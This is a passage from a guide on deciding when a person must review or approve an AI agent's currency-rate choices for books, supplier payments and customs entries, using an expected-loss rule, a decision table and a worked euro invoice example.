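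By the same rule, approving a source deserves much more care than approving an entry. If choosing the wrong source would cost 100 dollars on each of 1,000 invoices, the total loss is 100,000 dollars. With a 2% chance of a wrong choice, a reviewer who catches 81% of them saves 1,620 dollars on average. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% still saves 272 dollars on average, enough to pay for an hour or more of careful reading.

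The rule accounts for reversibility through L. If someone would probably notice a wrong ledger line and fix it for 20 dollars, a five-dollar review isn't worth its cost. If the same rate is used in a payment, the loss may be the full difference.

The rule has limits. A company often doesn't know p, but can estimate it by checking a random sample of entries. The catch rate also falls as the number of reviews rises, so each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective. And where a law or contract requires a person's approval, the entry needs it regardless of the calculation.

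### Deciding which check to use

The next table combines the rule with the approved source list. An effect is large if a plausible error would cause more than the break-even loss. A case is new if the agent is using a source for the first time or the value is well outside its usual range.

| Source status | Effect | Reversible? | New? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed for this purpose | Small | Either | No | Software compares the value with the issuer's file, and a person checks a sample |
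| Listed for this purpose | Large | Yes | No | The same comparison, then a person reviews the entry before the books close |
| Listed for this purpose | Large | No | No | The same comparison, then a person approves the entry before it takes effect |
| Listed for this purpose | Either | Either | Yes | A person approves the fetched value before the agent uses it, then the check for a routine case applies |
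| Listed only for another purpose | Either | Either | Either | Software blocks the value, and the agent looks for the source listed for this purpose |
| Not listed | Small | Yes | Either | The agent makes a provisional entry, and a person decides whether to list the source |
| Not listed | Small | No | Either | A person approves the source, then the entry |
| Not listed | Large | Either | Either | A person approves the source, then the entry |

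The invoice for 100,000 euros dated 21 May would go through the table several times. For the company's books, the list names the ECB rate, which the agent uses every day. Dividing by the rate instead of multiplying would put the entry off by almost 30,000 dollars. That is a large error, but the company can correct it until the books close. Software therefore compares 1.1599 with the ECB's file, and a person reviews the 115,990-dollar entry at the end of the month.

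When the company pays the supplier, the agent needs BTV's rate for customers buying euros. The payment is large and hard to reverse, so it must first be approved by a person who can see the rate of 1.1685, the total of 116,850 dollars and the supplier's account.

If the invoice is for imported goods, the agent might try to reuse the ECB rate in the US customs entry. The list allows that rate only for the books, so the software blocks the attempt. The agent then fetches the certified rate of 1.1589 if no proclaimed rate applies. If this is the company's first customs entry in euros, a person checks that rate against the regulation before the agent uses it. A person also approves the declared value of 115,890 dollars before the agent files the entry.

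Finally, suppose the ECB's file is unavailable and the agent proposes a rate from the currency website. The website isn't on the list and the effect is large, so the agent needs a person's approval to use it. The sensible decision is to refuse and wait for the ECB's file, since nobody has to post the invoice that afternoon.
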